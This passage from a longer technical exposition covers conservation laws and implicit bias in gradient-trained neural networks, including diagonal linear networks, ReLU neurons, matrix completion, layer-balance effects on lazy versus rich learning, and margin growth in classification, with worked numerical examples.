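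Counting the conservation laws is an open problem even for deep linear networks. For L square matrices of width D whose product has full rank, Nguyen and Montúfar show that there are at most (L − 1)·D² laws. This bound is loose, since it allows four laws for two 2-by-2 matrices, which have only three. They have a complete list for only one deep architecture, the polynomial network, where each neuron raises its input to a fixed power. For a neuron that squares its input, v·(u·x)², the quantity u² − 2·v² stays constant. The factor of 2 appears because doubling u requires dividing v by four to keep the output the same.

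### Laws from symmetric data

All these laws hold for any data. Real training sets often have symmetries, for instance when a developer adds rotated copies of every image. These symmetries restrict the possible gradients, which could allow more conservation laws. Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) find in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* that symmetric data sometimes does lead to additional laws.

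Their simplest example is a linear model with three weights and squared error. Each training input appears in all three cyclic orders, such as (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1), with the same target. For any such dataset, gradient flow conserves

(w1 − w2) / (w1 + w2 − 2·w3).

We can split the weights into their average and their deviations from it. The squared error, averaged over the three orders, depends on the deviations only through the sum of their squares, so they all shrink by the same factor. Weights of (4, 2, 0) have deviations (2, 0, −2) and a conserved ratio of 1/3. When the deviations have shrunk to (1, 0, −1), the ratio is still 1/3, whatever the average has become. The three-step symmetry of the data creates a continuous rotation symmetry of the weights, and the ratio gives the angle, as in the repaired rotation above.

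Galley and colleagues trained this model on four random examples, with and without the extra orderings, in six runs of 150 steps each. The ratio stayed constant almost to numerical precision with the extra orderings and drifted several orders of magnitude more without them. In a second test, they used an attention layer without softmax and approximated all rotations of the token features with 4,096 random ones. The predicted quantity, the space spanned by the query, key and value weights together, again drifted far less with the rotated data than with ordinary data.

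The new law in the linear model gives little information about the end of training. If any training input has unequal coordinates, the deviations shrink to zero and the ratio becomes 0/0. If every input has equal coordinates, the deviations stay at their initial values.

Whether symmetric data adds conservation laws also depends on the loss. Squared error contains only linear and quadratic terms, so averaging over symmetric copies can cancel some gradient directions. The logistic loss, a standard loss for two-class problems, has infinitely many terms, and varying the label lets one recover each copy's gradient separately. For losses of this kind and finite symmetry groups, Galley and colleagues prove that symmetric data adds no conservation laws for almost all starting points.

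### The cost of holding for every dataset

A law that holds for any dataset is available before training, as a prediction requires. Tran and colleagues consider only such laws, arguing that laws tied to one dataset could make the problem trivial or ill-defined. A single fixed dataset gives only one gradient at each parameter setting, so by the counting rule the number of laws is the number of parameters minus one. In the two-weight model from the first section, this gives 2 − 1 = 1, the quantity 2·w1 − w2. In a ReLU network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, it gives 1,099, but finding them all would amount to solving for the whole path of training. Only 100 of them, the imbalances, hold for every dataset.

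Suppose this network has to fit 20 examples. The examples impose 20 equations on its 1,100 weights and the laws impose another 100, which typically leaves a 980-dimensional set of solutions. Fixing a neuron's imbalance only fixes how far the neuron has been rescaled, and rescaling doesn't change the network's function. The laws therefore don't rule out any small change to the function that was possible without them.

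Marcotte and colleagues described conservation laws in 2023 as a "weak" form of implicit bias. Nguyen and Montúfar add that when a network has more symmetries than conservation laws, the starting values of the conserved quantities can't determine which minimum training reaches. They can still determine some of its properties. In a small regression task with a two-layer linear network, the starting values fix the singular values of the learned weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs.

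The laws can also rule out some functions. Suppose one ReLU neuron starts at u = 2 and v = 3, and another at u = 3 and v = 2. Both compute the same function, which returns 6 on the input 1, but their imbalances, u² − v², are −5 and 5. If each is then trained to return −5 on the input 1, v must become negative. For the first neuron, v² = u² + 5, so v can never reach zero. Instead u falls to zero, and the neuron dies with an output of 0. For the second, u² = v² + 5, so v can pass through zero, and training succeeds at about u = 2.84 and v = −1.76. As Tran and colleagues describe, the weights with a given imbalance form two separate curves, and gradient flow can't jump between them. If the target is 5 instead of −5, both neurons reach it and end up computing the same function.

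## From the starting imbalance to the solution found in regression

Some researchers reasonably find these conserved quantities uninteresting, because the conserved quantity of a functional symmetry only distinguishes between parameter settings that behave alike. Energy in physics is more informative, since two planets with different energies follow different orbits. The neurons with imbalances of −5 and 5 in the previous section are a counterexample to this argument, but a special one because one of them died during training.

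The argument is right about networks that have finished training. A model that we can solve from start to finish is the easiest place to check whether it is also right about training itself.

### A network with an exact solution

The two-weight model multiplied each input by one weight. A diagonal linear network computes the same kind of function, β1·x1 + β2·x2, but builds each coefficient from two weights:

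βi = ui² − vi².

The name comes from an equivalent form, β = a·b, in which each input has its own hidden neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, so the weight matrices are diagonal. Setting a = u + v and b = u − v gives a·b = u² − v² and a² − b² = 4·u·v. Gradient flow follows the same path in both forms, but twice as fast when the parameters are u and v. Gradient flow keeps the imbalance a² − b² constant, so u·v also stays constant, at a quarter of the imbalance.

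We can confirm this with the earlier training example, input (1, 2) with target 5, whose error is now r = β1 + 2·β2 − 5. Under gradient flow, ui changes at the rate −2r·xi·ui and vi at the rate 2r·xi·vi. When ui grows at a rate of 1% per unit of time, vi shrinks at the same rate, so their product stays constant.

Suppose every u and v starts at the same positive number α. Both coefficients are then zero, so the network returns 0 on every input, whatever α is. As training proceeds, each u grows by some factor and its v shrinks by the same factor. The logarithm of this factor is twice as large for the second coordinate, because x2 is twice x1. This gives

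β1 = 2α²·sinh(ν) and β2 = 2α²·sinh(2ν),

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2 and ν is −4 times the error r accumulated over training. Training ends at the value of ν for which β1 + 2·β2 = 5:

| Starting value α | Imbalance, 4α² | Final (β1, β2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | (1.000, 2.000) |
| 1 | 4 | (0.925, 2.038) |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | (0.155, 2.422) |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | (0.016, 2.492) |

All four networks start out computing the same function, train on the same example and reach zero loss, but on the new input (1, 0) the first returns 1 and the last returns 0.016. The runs differ only in the conserved quantity, so the objection does not hold for training.

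### How the conserved quantity steers training

Each coefficient changes at the rate −4r·xi·(ui² + vi²). Two networks with the same β can have different values of u² + v². For example, u = 2, v = 1 and u = √3, v = 0 both give β = 3, so the two networks compute the same function. But u² + v² is 5 in the first and 3 in the second, so the first responds to the same error 5/3 times as fast. The conserved quantity therefore determines how a network will respond to further training, even though it gives no information about what the network computes now.

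Since u·v stays at α², u² + v² equals √(β² + 4α⁴). When α is large, this root hardly changes, so β2 moves about twice as fast as β1 throughout, as in the two-weight model, and training ends near (1, 2). When α is small, the root is close to |β| once a coefficient has begun to grow, so the coefficient grows at a rate roughly proportional to its current size. The second coefficient's percentage growth rate is twice the first's. In the run from α = 0.01, the first coefficient's growth factor e^ν reaches 158, while the second's, e^(2ν), reaches about 25,000.

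The conservation laws can't do this alone. The network has four weights, the two laws impose two conditions and the training example imposes a third, which leaves a curve of possible solutions. The missing condition comes from the data. Throughout training,

2·arcsinh(β1/2α²) − arcsinh(β2/2α²) = 0,

where arcsinh is the inverse of sinh. For large α, arcsinh(z) is close to z, and this becomes 2·β1 − β2 = 0, the conserved quantity of the two-weight model when it starts from zero. For small α, the line becomes a sharply bent curve that meets the solutions somewhere else. A law that holds for every dataset therefore sets the shape of a law that holds only for this one.

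### The penalty that training minimises

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, describe the end point for any number of coefficients and examples. If gradient flow from this start fits the data, it reaches the solution with the smallest value of

Q(β) = α²·[q(β1/α²) + q(β2/α²) + …], with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

The penalty Q summarises the path of training and isn't added to the loss. Its slope with respect to βi is arcsinh(βi/2α²), which equals ν·xi in the example, so the gradient of Q is a multiple of the training input. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the line of solutions. Because Q is strictly convex (bowl-shaped), the solution that training finds is the single point on that line where Q is lowest.

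When β is small compared with α², q(z) is close to z²/4 and Q is proportional to the sum of squared coefficients. When β is large compared with α², q(z) grows roughly like |z|·ln|z|. As α shrinks, the factor ln(1/α²), which all the coefficients share, dominates, and Q becomes nearly proportional to the sum of their absolute values.

The solution (1, 2) has a smaller sum of squares than the solution (0, 2.5), 5 against 6.25, but a larger sum of absolute values, 3 against 2.5. The penalty is smaller for (1, 2) at α = 1 (1.18 against 1.42), but smaller for (0, 2.5) at α = 0.01 (22.8 against 26.0).

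A solution with a small sum of absolute values usually has many coefficients at or near zero. This helps it predict new data if the true relationship involves few of the input variables. Woodworth and colleagues consider data generated by r nonzero coefficients out of d. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values predicts well with on the order of r·log d examples, whereas the one with the smallest sum of squares needs on the order of d. If most variables each have a small effect, minimizing the sum of absolute values has no such advantage.

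The starting weights may have to be extremely small. In the example, α ≈ 0.016 is enough to make β2 100 times as large as β1. If the training input were (1, 1.1) instead, the same ratio would require α ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹, because the second coefficient would have only a slight advantage. Woodworth and colleagues prove that some problems need exponentially small starting weights, and suggest this is one reason the limiting behaviour was hard to show in earlier experiments. With three or more layers, where β = u^D − v^D for depth D, the limits are the same but the starting weights don't have to be nearly as small.

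Q differs from straight-line distance from the start, which was the correct rule for the two-weight model. For α = 0.01, the solution nearest to the starting values of u and v has β1 ≈ 0.00035, about 45 times smaller than the 0.016 that gradient flow reaches.

These results are for regression. In classification, according to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), a network that starts with large weights reaches the same bias as one that starts with small weights if it is trained long enough.

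### Layer balance and architecture

In the runs above, α changed the size of the weights and the imbalance together. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) separates the two and derives the penalty from conserved quantities alone. For β = a·b starting from zero output, the penalty depends on the starting weights only through the squared imbalance, (a² − b²)². This result is the most direct answer to the objection that the imbalance is just bookkeeping.

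They also study a network with two pairs of weights per coefficient, β = a·b − c·d, in which the pairs start out equal and cancel. The two imbalances then cancel in the penalty too, which depends instead on another conserved quantity, a·c + b·d. This quantity starts at a² + b². If one network starts with a = b = 0.1 and another with a = 0.01 and b = 1, the product a·b is 0.01 in both, but a² + b² is 0.02 in the first and about 1 in the second. Trained on the example, the first reaches (0.155, 2.42) and the second about (0.81, 2.09), so the product of the layers' weights is not enough to predict the solution.

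Azulay and colleagues tested this on regression problems with 100 examples and 1,000 coefficients, five of which were nonzero. With more unequal layers at the start, the error on new data rose towards that of the sum-of-squares solution, even when the starting products were quite small. In nonlinear networks, too, the relative scale of the layers affects how much the internal features change.

The solution depends on the architecture as well as the starting weights. In a fully connected linear network, every hidden neuron receives all the inputs. If one such neuron starts with tiny weights and trains on the input (1, 2), its incoming weights can only move along (1, 2), so the network ends near β = (1, 2). Azulay and colleagues prove that a two-layer network of this kind with one output reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares as its starting weights shrink to zero, however many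 hidden neurons it has. A diagonal network trained on the same data from equally tiny weights ends near (0, 2.5). Small starting weights therefore lead to sparse solutions in the diagonal network but not in the fully connected one, even though both can represent exactly the same functions.

### A single ReLU neuron

These penalties depend on the starting weights and the architecture but not on the data, which matter only because the solution must fit them. This makes the penalties useful for prediction, but the approach fails for very simple nonlinear networks.

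Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, study one neuron, ReLU(w·x), with three weights that start at zero. It trains on three examples:

- (3, −1, 0) with target 16
- (4, 2, 0) with target 18
- (0, γ, γ) with target 0, where γ is a number that the researcher chooses.

The first two examples require w1 = 5 and w2 = −1. For any positive γ, the third example requires only that w3 be at most 1, which keeps the neuron's output at 0. So the set of solutions is the same for every positive γ.

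Gradient flow nevertheless reaches different solutions. Early in training w2 rises above zero, so the neuron is active on the third example and its output is too high. Training corrects this partly by lowering w3. Later w2 falls, the neuron becomes inactive on that example, and w3 stops changing. A larger γ makes the correction stronger, and the final w3 is about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

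If training always picked the solution with the smallest value of some penalty on the weights, the end points for γ = 1, 2 and 5 would all share the lowest penalty, because the solutions are the same in each case. Rotating and rescaling the data produces more such ties, and Vardi and Shamir prove that they link every nonzero setting of the weights. The penalty must therefore be constant everywhere except possibly at zero, so it can't predict which solution training picks.

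The sum of squares still works as an approximation. Vardi and Shamir prove that if gradient flow fits the data, it ends at most twice as far from its starting point as the nearest solution is. This follows because, for a ReLU neuron, the distance to any given solution never increases during training, so the end point is no further from the nearest solution than the start was. In the example, the discrepancy is much smaller than the bound. With γ = 5, the final weights are less than 0.1% longer than the shortest solution, (5, −1, 0). The two still give different functions, since on the new input (0, 0, −1) the trained neuron returns about 0.21 and the shortest solution returns 0.

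If the neuron's nonlinear function always increases, as the leaky ReLU does by keeping a small slope for negative inputs, gradient flow that fits the data reaches exactly the nearest solution. With an ordinary ReLU, it can miss that solution because the function is flat for negative inputs.

Adding a trainable outgoing weight brings back the conserved imbalance. For this network, Vardi and Shamir show that a penalty on the weights can express only the balance between the layers. Their proof assumes that, as the initial weights approach zero, the third weight behaves as it does in their simulations. Unlike in the diagonal network, the conservation law here can't be turned into a preference among functions. A penalty that also depends on the data remains possible, and Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for one.

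### Filling in a missing matrix entry

A simple penalty may also fail to explain which solution a linear network learns. In matrix completion, a network is trained on some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the rest. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) uses a 2-by-2 matrix whose top-right and bottom-left entries should be 1, whose bottom-right entry should be 0, and whose top-left entry, t, is unknown. The model represents the matrix as a product of two or more trainable matrices.

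Setting t = 0 minimizes most common measures of matrix size, and minimizing any norm keeps t bounded. But every solution has determinant t·0 − 1·1 = −1. Razin and Cohen start from balanced layers, where all the conserved quantities are zero, and show that the determinant of the product never changes sign. If it starts out positive, t and every norm of the matrix go to infinity as the loss goes to zero. For example, when the bottom-right entry is 0.01 and the other two observed entries are 1, a positive determinant requires t > 100.

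Under common random starts, the determinant is positive half the time, however small the starting weights are. Every balanced start has the same conserved values, so a forecaster can't use them to predict whether t will diverge, but can use the sign of the determinant, which is known before training. This resembles the two separate curves for the ReLU neurons in the previous section.

As its size grows, the matrix gets closer to rank 1, meaning that one row is a multiple of the other, as with the rows (100, 1) and (1, 0.01). Razin and Cohen therefore propose that training reduces rank rather than size, and they find a similar tendency towards low rank in experiments with tensors, the higher-dimensional versions of matrices. Their proof covers only matrix problems of this type, so the proposal remains a hypothesis for the wider class of networks. The infinite value also depends on the target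 being exactly 0. With a target of 0.1 in that corner, t only has to exceed about 10, which is still far from the smallest solution.

### Typical data and finite steps

Vardi and Shamir chose their three examples to make the penalty fail. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead study random inputs with many more features than examples. They train the incoming weights of one or two ReLU neurons by ordinary gradient descent with small steps. With high probability, the result is close but not equal to the solution with the smallest sum of squares.

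For n examples with d independent features of equal variance, the gap is proportional to √(n/d). With 100 examples and a million features, this is 0.01, up to a constant factor. Inputs with so many random features are almost perpendicular to one another, so correcting the output on one example hardly changes the output on the others. The set of examples on which each neuron is active soon stops changing, and after that the neuron behaves like a linear model. The theorem requires d to exceed n² by a large constant factor, so it applies only to data with far more features than examples. Within that range, Lai and colleagues prove both upper and lower bounds on the gap, so the smallest-norm rule is a good approximation but not an exact one.

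The solution a diagonal network reaches can still be described exactly under realistic training, but the description is harder to use. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) analyses networks of any depth under gradient descent with finite steps, including the stochastic version, which uses a random batch of examples at each step. If the steps are small enough, training still converges to the minimiser of a penalty, but the starting value in that penalty is shifted from the true one by an amount that depends on the step size and the entire path of training.

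The two-coefficient example shows where the shift comes from. With a step size of 0.01, the first step reduces u·v by 1% for the first coefficient and by 4% for the second, so they no longer share an α. Nobody can calculate the total shift without running the training, so a forecast can't use it. But Bartolomaeus and Rauhut bound the shift in terms of the step size, and it vanishes as the steps shrink, so the gradient-flow formula is a usable forecast when the steps are small.

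Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) used this drift in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*. For a coefficient w = u·v, each step multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²g², where η is the step size and g is the slope of the loss with respect to w. With η = 0.1 and g = 2, the factor is 0.96. Repeated steps can push the network towards balanced weights, which favour coefficients near zero. The researchers then looked for a formula whose drift would favour −1 and 1 instead, and found w = v·(3u² − v² + 3)/2, which equals 1 at u = 0, v = 1 and −1 at u = 0, v = −1.

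Aladrah and colleagues tested the method by recovering the signs of interactions in a simple model of magnetism. Without any added penalty, it did about as well as a standard model with a carefully tuned penalty for values other than −1 and 1. The task was linear in the unknown interactions, and the theory assumes that the coefficients settle much faster than the conserved quantity drifts. Within those limits, a symmetry and its conserved quantity let them choose in advance which solutions training would tend to reach.

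## Layer scale at the start and the features a network learns

In a diagonal network that starts from zero output, the solution depends on the size of the imbalance between layers but not on its sign. Each weight in such a network is a single number, which can only grow, shrink or change sign. A neuron with several inputs can also change their relative weights, and then the solution also depends on which layer starts out larger.

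### Lazy and rich learning

A network's features are the properties of the input that its hidden neurons respond to. Training changes these features substantially in rich learning, but in lazy learning it leaves them nearly fixed and mostly changes how the network combines them.

Researchers usually measure the difference with the tangent kernel. For each pair of inputs, it gives the amount by which a small training step on one changes the output on the other. In the two-weight model from the first section, this amount is proportional to the dot product of the inputs. The dot product of (1, 2) with itself is 5 and with (1, 0) is 1, so training on (1, 2) until its output rises by 1 always raises the output on (1, 0) by 0.2. A lazy network has a more complicated kernel, but it also stays nearly constant, so researchers can calculate the final outputs from the kernel at the start. In a rich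 network, the kernel changes during training, so this calculation fails.

The best-known cause of lazy learning is a large overall scale. Simon and colleagues report that scaling a network's output up makes training lazier and scaling it down promotes feature learning, at both finite and infinite width. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relative scale of the layers also matters, and explains why by solving a small model exactly.

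### One neuron and three starting balances

The model is a linear network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = a·(w·x), where w is a vector of incoming weights and a is a single outgoing weight. The two layers may have different learning rates, η_w and η_a. Gradient flow conserves

δ = η_w·a² − η_a·‖w‖².

With equal learning rates of 1, δ is the neuron's imbalance with the sign reversed.

The gradient for each layer is multiplied by the other layer's weights, so each layer learns faster when the other's weights are larger. If a is large and w is small, the first layer learns faster, and Kunin and colleagues call the start upstream (δ > 0). If w is larger, the second layer learns faster and the start is downstream (δ < 0). A balanced start has δ = 0.

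When w has two coordinates, the points (w1, w2, a) with a given δ form a surface, and training can't leave it:

- For positive δ, the surface consists of two separate bowls, one with a positive and one with a negative. Since a² is at least δ, a can never change sign.
- For δ = 0, the bowls become two cones that touch at the origin. The gradient is zero there, so gradient flow can't cross from one to the other.
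- For negative δ, the surface is a single piece with a narrow waist, like a cooling tower, and a can pass through zero.

Suppose the network trains on the earlier example, input (1, 2) with target 5. The gradient moves w only in the direction (1, 2), so 2·w1 − w2 stays constant. This condition, the value of δ and the fitted example give three equations for the three weights. The runs below all start from the same function, which returns x1:

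| Start | δ | Final a | Final w | Turn of w | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, w = (0.1, 0) | 99.99 | 10.002 | (0.180, 0.160) | 42° | 1.80 |
| a = 1, w = (1, 0) | 0 | 1.63 | (1.41, 0.82) | 30° | 2.31 |
| a = 0.1, w = (10, 0) | −99.99 | 0.497 | (10.01, 0.024) | 0.1° | 4.98 |

The upstream run hardly changes a. It ends near the coefficients (1.8, 1.6), the solution closest to the starting function, as the two-weight model would. The downstream run keeps w almost fixed and multiplies a by five, so it ends near (5, 0), which has the same direction as the start.

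Both results follow from the kernel, which for inputs x and x′ equals a²·(x·x′) + (w·x)·(w·x′). In the upstream run the first term dominates, so the output on (1, 0) rises by 0.2 for every unit the output on (1, 2) rises. Training has to raise the output on (1, 2) from 1 to 5, which adds 0.8 to the output on (1, 0). In the downstream run the two outputs rise almost equally, by about 4, because the second term dominates.

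Kunin and colleagues prove that, for any number of examples, training minimises a penalty that favours both a small solution and one that keeps the starting direction, with δ setting the balance. If the network starts close to zero, computing 0.01·x1, the upstream and balanced runs end with outputs of 1.01 and 1.12 on (1, 0), close to the smallest solution's output of 1. The downstream run still ends at 4.98 if w starts at (10, 0).

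### How size and direction evolve

With enough data only one function fits, and δ affects only the path and the final weights. Suppose the training examples are (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target 2, so the coefficients must be (1, 2). Let μ = a·‖w‖ be the signed size of the learned function, and φ the cosine of the angle between w and (1, 2). With learning rates of 1,

dμ/dt = √(δ² + 4μ²)·(√5·φ − μ)

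dφ/dt = 2√5·μ·(1 − φ²) / (√(δ² + 4μ²) − δ),

where √5 is the length of (1, 2). Kunin and colleagues solve these equations exactly, and their solutions match simulated gradient flow for δ between −4 and 4.

From the three starts in the table, w comes within 6 degrees of the right direction after about 0.016 units of time in the upstream run, 1.1 in the balanced run and 60 in the downstream run. A downstream network first quickly adjusts its size to the best value for its current direction. It then turns w slowly while a is small, and a larger |δ| makes the delay longer. Kunin and colleagues call this the delayed rich regime, because the kernel stays nearly still at first and then changes.

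The direction of w turns fastest in the upstream network, yet the network's learning is lazy by the kernel measure. At the end, a² is about 100 and ‖w‖² about 0.05, so the direction w has learned contributes almost nothing to the kernel. With a balanced start, the two terms of the kernel are similar in size and the kernel changes as soon as w does, so fast feature learning in linear networks requires balance.

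### Which layer holds the features

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) extend the exact solutions to two-layer linear networks with several outputs in *From Lazy to Rich*. They assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. They also assume the conserved matrix W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ equals λ times the identity, so λ is the value of δ for every hidden neuron. Wide networks with standard random starting weights approximately meet this last condition.

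A linear task splits into independent components, each with a strength given by a singular value. Suppose the strengths are 3 and 1, and the network starts aligned with both components at strength 0.01. With λ = 0, learning is rich, and the network learns the stronger component first. That component is half learned after 0.95 units of time and the weaker one after 2.3, and each follows an S-shaped curve. With λ = 100 or −100, learning is lazy, and both components are half learned after about 0.007 units and follow an exponential curve.

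After training, a component of strength s has squared size √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 in the first layer and √(s² + λ²/4) + λ/2 in the second. When λ = 0, components of strengths 3 and 1 have squared sizes 3 and 1 in both layers. When λ = 8, their squared sizes are 9 and 8.1 in the second layer and 1 and 0.12 in the first. The layer that started large represents both components almost equally, so the task's structure, here the difference in strength between the components, appears mainly in the small layer.

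These networks all compute the same final function, so their differences appear only when their weights are disturbed or they are trained further. If the networks have as many outputs as inputs, small random noise in the weights harms the one with λ = 8 more than twice as much as the balanced one. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a small hierarchy of living things, then taught them a new feature of one item and tested whether they extended it to related items. Networks with zero or positive λ did so, and more strongly as λ rose. Networks with negative λ did not, because their large first layer represented each item as unrelated to the rest.

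The effect of λ also depends on the network's shape. A network with more inputs than outputs is lazy for large positive λ and goes through the delayed rich regime for large negative λ. In the delayed rich regime, the first layer barely moves, but its few hidden neurons may not carry the information the task needs, so they eventually have to change direction. For a network with more outputs than inputs, the signs of λ are reversed.

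### How a ReLU changes the result

The direction of w also determines which inputs activate a ReLU neuron. Suppose the neuron computes a·ReLU(w·x) and trains on the input (1, 2) from the three starts in the table. It stays active on that input, so its weights follow the same paths as before. At the start it is inactive on the new input (−1, 2), and a training step on (1, 2) does not change its output there.

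In the upstream run, w turns far enough to activate the neuron on (−1, 2). The kernel entry for the two inputs increases from 0 to about 300, and the output on (−1, 2) increases from 0 to 1.40. The total weight change is only 0.18, compared with 1.12 in the balanced run. In the downstream run, w barely turns, and the neuron stays inactive on (−1, 2).

An upstream start makes learning lazy in a linear network but can make feature learning faster in a ReLU network. Smaller incoming weights strengthen this speedup because an update of the same size turns a shorter weight vector further.

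### Experiments on starting scale

Kunin and colleagues tested this by training a student network of 50 ReLU neurons to imitate a teacher network of three. The student's neurons start in pairs with equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so the student initially returns zero on every input. This let them vary the overall scale τ and the balance δ without changing the starting function. At τ = 0.1, setting δ = 1 gives outgoing weights of size about 1 and incoming weights of length about 0.01, while δ = −1 swaps the two sizes.

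In a version with two input coordinates and 20 examples, four students started from the same random directions. With δ = 0, the student at τ = 0.1 learned in the rich regime and the one at τ = 2 in the lazy regime. At τ = 0.1, the student's neurons lined up closely with the teacher's when δ = 1 but showed no alignment after a million steps when δ = −1.

A larger version used 100 coordinates, 1,000 examples and 16 random seeds, with τ between 0.1 and 2 and δ between −1 and 1. Kunin and colleagues found lazy learning at large τ, rich learning at small τ, and the fastest rich learning at small τ with large positive δ. This combination also gave the lowest error on 10,000 new inputs. It greatly changed which neurons were active while moving the weights only a little, as the one-neuron example suggests.

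They then changed the starting scale of early layers in four more realistic settings:

- **Handwritten digits.** In LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, they divided the first layer's weights by a factor α and multiplied the last layer's by α. Over eight runs for each setting, α controlled how much the kernel and the pattern of active neurons changed.
- **Image filters.** A small residual network learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with filters of 15 by 15 pixels, large enough to inspect. Networks whose filters started small learned smoother ones, closer to the edge detectors that often appear in image models. Accuracy was about the same in all of them.
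- **Hierarchical data.** Each class label expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on down to a string of eight, with four interchangeable expansions at every step. The task has 96 rules and 131,072 possible strings. Six values of α from 0.03 to 10, with six seeds each, showed that upstream starts reduce the number of examples a network with three hidden layers needs.
- **Modular arithmetic.** A one-layer transformer learned arithmetic with remainders, a task that often produces grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and generalises only much later. The researchers tried five values of α and five output scales, with five seeds and up to 30,000 steps. Dividing the embeddings, under 6% of the parameters, by a larger α cut the time to 99% validation accuracy. The fastest runs combined this with a small output scale.

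These are good tests of the intervention but weaker tests of the theory. Kunin and colleagues analyse linear networks of any depth but nonlinear networks with only two layers, and they say the theory's main limitation is that it is difficult to extend to deeper nonlinear networks. The theory also assumes gradient flow. The image model normalises the outputs of its filters, so the relevant conserved quantity is the length of each filter rather than δ. A normalised filter of half the length turns four times as fast, which gives the same qualitative prediction for a different reason.

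Two papers partly support this picture. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) also associates feature learning with a second layer that starts larger than the first. But it describes a regime where the second layer changes significantly, whereas an upstream start in the one-neuron model mostly changes the first. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports only slightly stronger alignment from smaller starting weights. In its multilayer network trained on CIFAR-10, the layers became most balanced at a learning rate of 0.01 and less balanced at higher and lower rates. The starting balance is therefore not a reliable guide to the balance later in ordinary training.

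### From the learning regime to particular outputs

δ meets the timing condition from the first section because a researcher can calculate it before training. Its effect on average error also held across 16 seeds. But average error doesn't predict a network's output on a given input, and Kunin and colleagues don't offer such a prediction for ReLU networks. In the modular arithmetic task, the starting scale affected when the network found the right answers but didn't change the answers themselves.

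Predicting even the learning regime requires knowing the overall scale as well as δ. Kunin and colleagues point out that two standard ways of scaling wide networks, one lazy and one rich, give the neurons the same distribution of δ, centred on zero.

The trained network's output on a particular input also depends on the neurons' starting directions. For example, a network of two ReLU neurons with the same incoming weights w and outgoing weights of 0.01 and −0.01 returns zero everywhere before training. It then trains on the input (1, 2) with target 5. If both neurons start with w = (10, 0), the trained network returns about 5 on (1, 0). If they start with w = (0, 10), it returns about 0. The starting function, the data, the final loss and δ are the same in both runs.

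If the outgoing weights are instead 10 and −10 and the incoming weights have length 0.01, the same two starting directions lead to outputs of 1.00 and 0.96. The neurons turn so far that little of their starting direction remains, and the training example almost entirely determines the result. In a downstream network the starting directions persist, though their effects partly average out when many neurons point in random directions. So δ helps predict how much the outputs of two training runs with different random seeds will differ on new inputs, even when it can't predict either run's output.

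## Classification, margins and the choice of optimiser

In regression, a network can match its targets exactly and then stop changing, so the starting weights permanently affect the solution. In classification, there is usually no such stopping point, so the weights keep growing. The influence of their starting values fades, but so slowly that it can still determine some outputs when training ends.

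### Why the weights keep growing

Suppose the two-weight model from the first section sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output, w1·x1 + w2·x2. The training inputs are (1, 2), labelled +1, and (−1, −2), labelled −1. Multiplying the output by the label gives a score q that is positive when the classification is correct. For both examples, q = w1 + 2·w2.

The logistic loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−q)), which is 0.69 at q = 0 and 0.000045 at q = 10. Increasing q always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it and gradient flow increases q for ever. Doubling both weights doesn't change the sign of any output, so the direction in which the weights grow is enough to predict the classes.

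Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found this direction for linear classifiers. If some linear classifier gets every training example right and the steps are small enough, gradient descent tends towards the direction with the largest margin, whatever its starting point. The margin is the smallest q in the training set divided by the length of the weight vector, which equals the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training input. In the example, the direction (1, 2) has the largest possible margin, 5/√5 = 2.24, and (1, 1) has a margin of 3/√2 = 2.12.

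The nearest inputs determine the direction because each example's pull on the weights shrinks like e^(−q). For inputs of similar length, an example with q = 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with q = 20. When the weights double, both values of q double and the ratio rises to about 500 million.

### How slowly the start fades

Gradient flow still conserves 2·w1 − w2 in this example, since both inputs lie on the same line. In regression, the value of this quantity determined the end point. Here it stays constant while the weights grow, so its effect on their direction shrinks towards zero.

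From (0, 0), the weights always point along (1, 2) and put the new input (3, −2) in the − class, because 3 − 4 = −1. From (3, 0), where the conserved quantity is 6, the answer starts out as + and changes only after an enormous time:

| Time | Training loss | Weights | Output on (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.097 | (3, 0) | 9 |
| 100 | 0.002 | (3.8, 1.6) | 8.2 |
| 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | (5.6, 5.2) | 6.4 |
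| 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | (8.4, 10.8) | 3.6 |
| 7 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | (12, 18) | 0 |

When training starts from (3, 0) and runs for any practical length of time, the largest-margin rule predicts the wrong class for this input, but a forecast that also used the conserved quantity would predict the right one.

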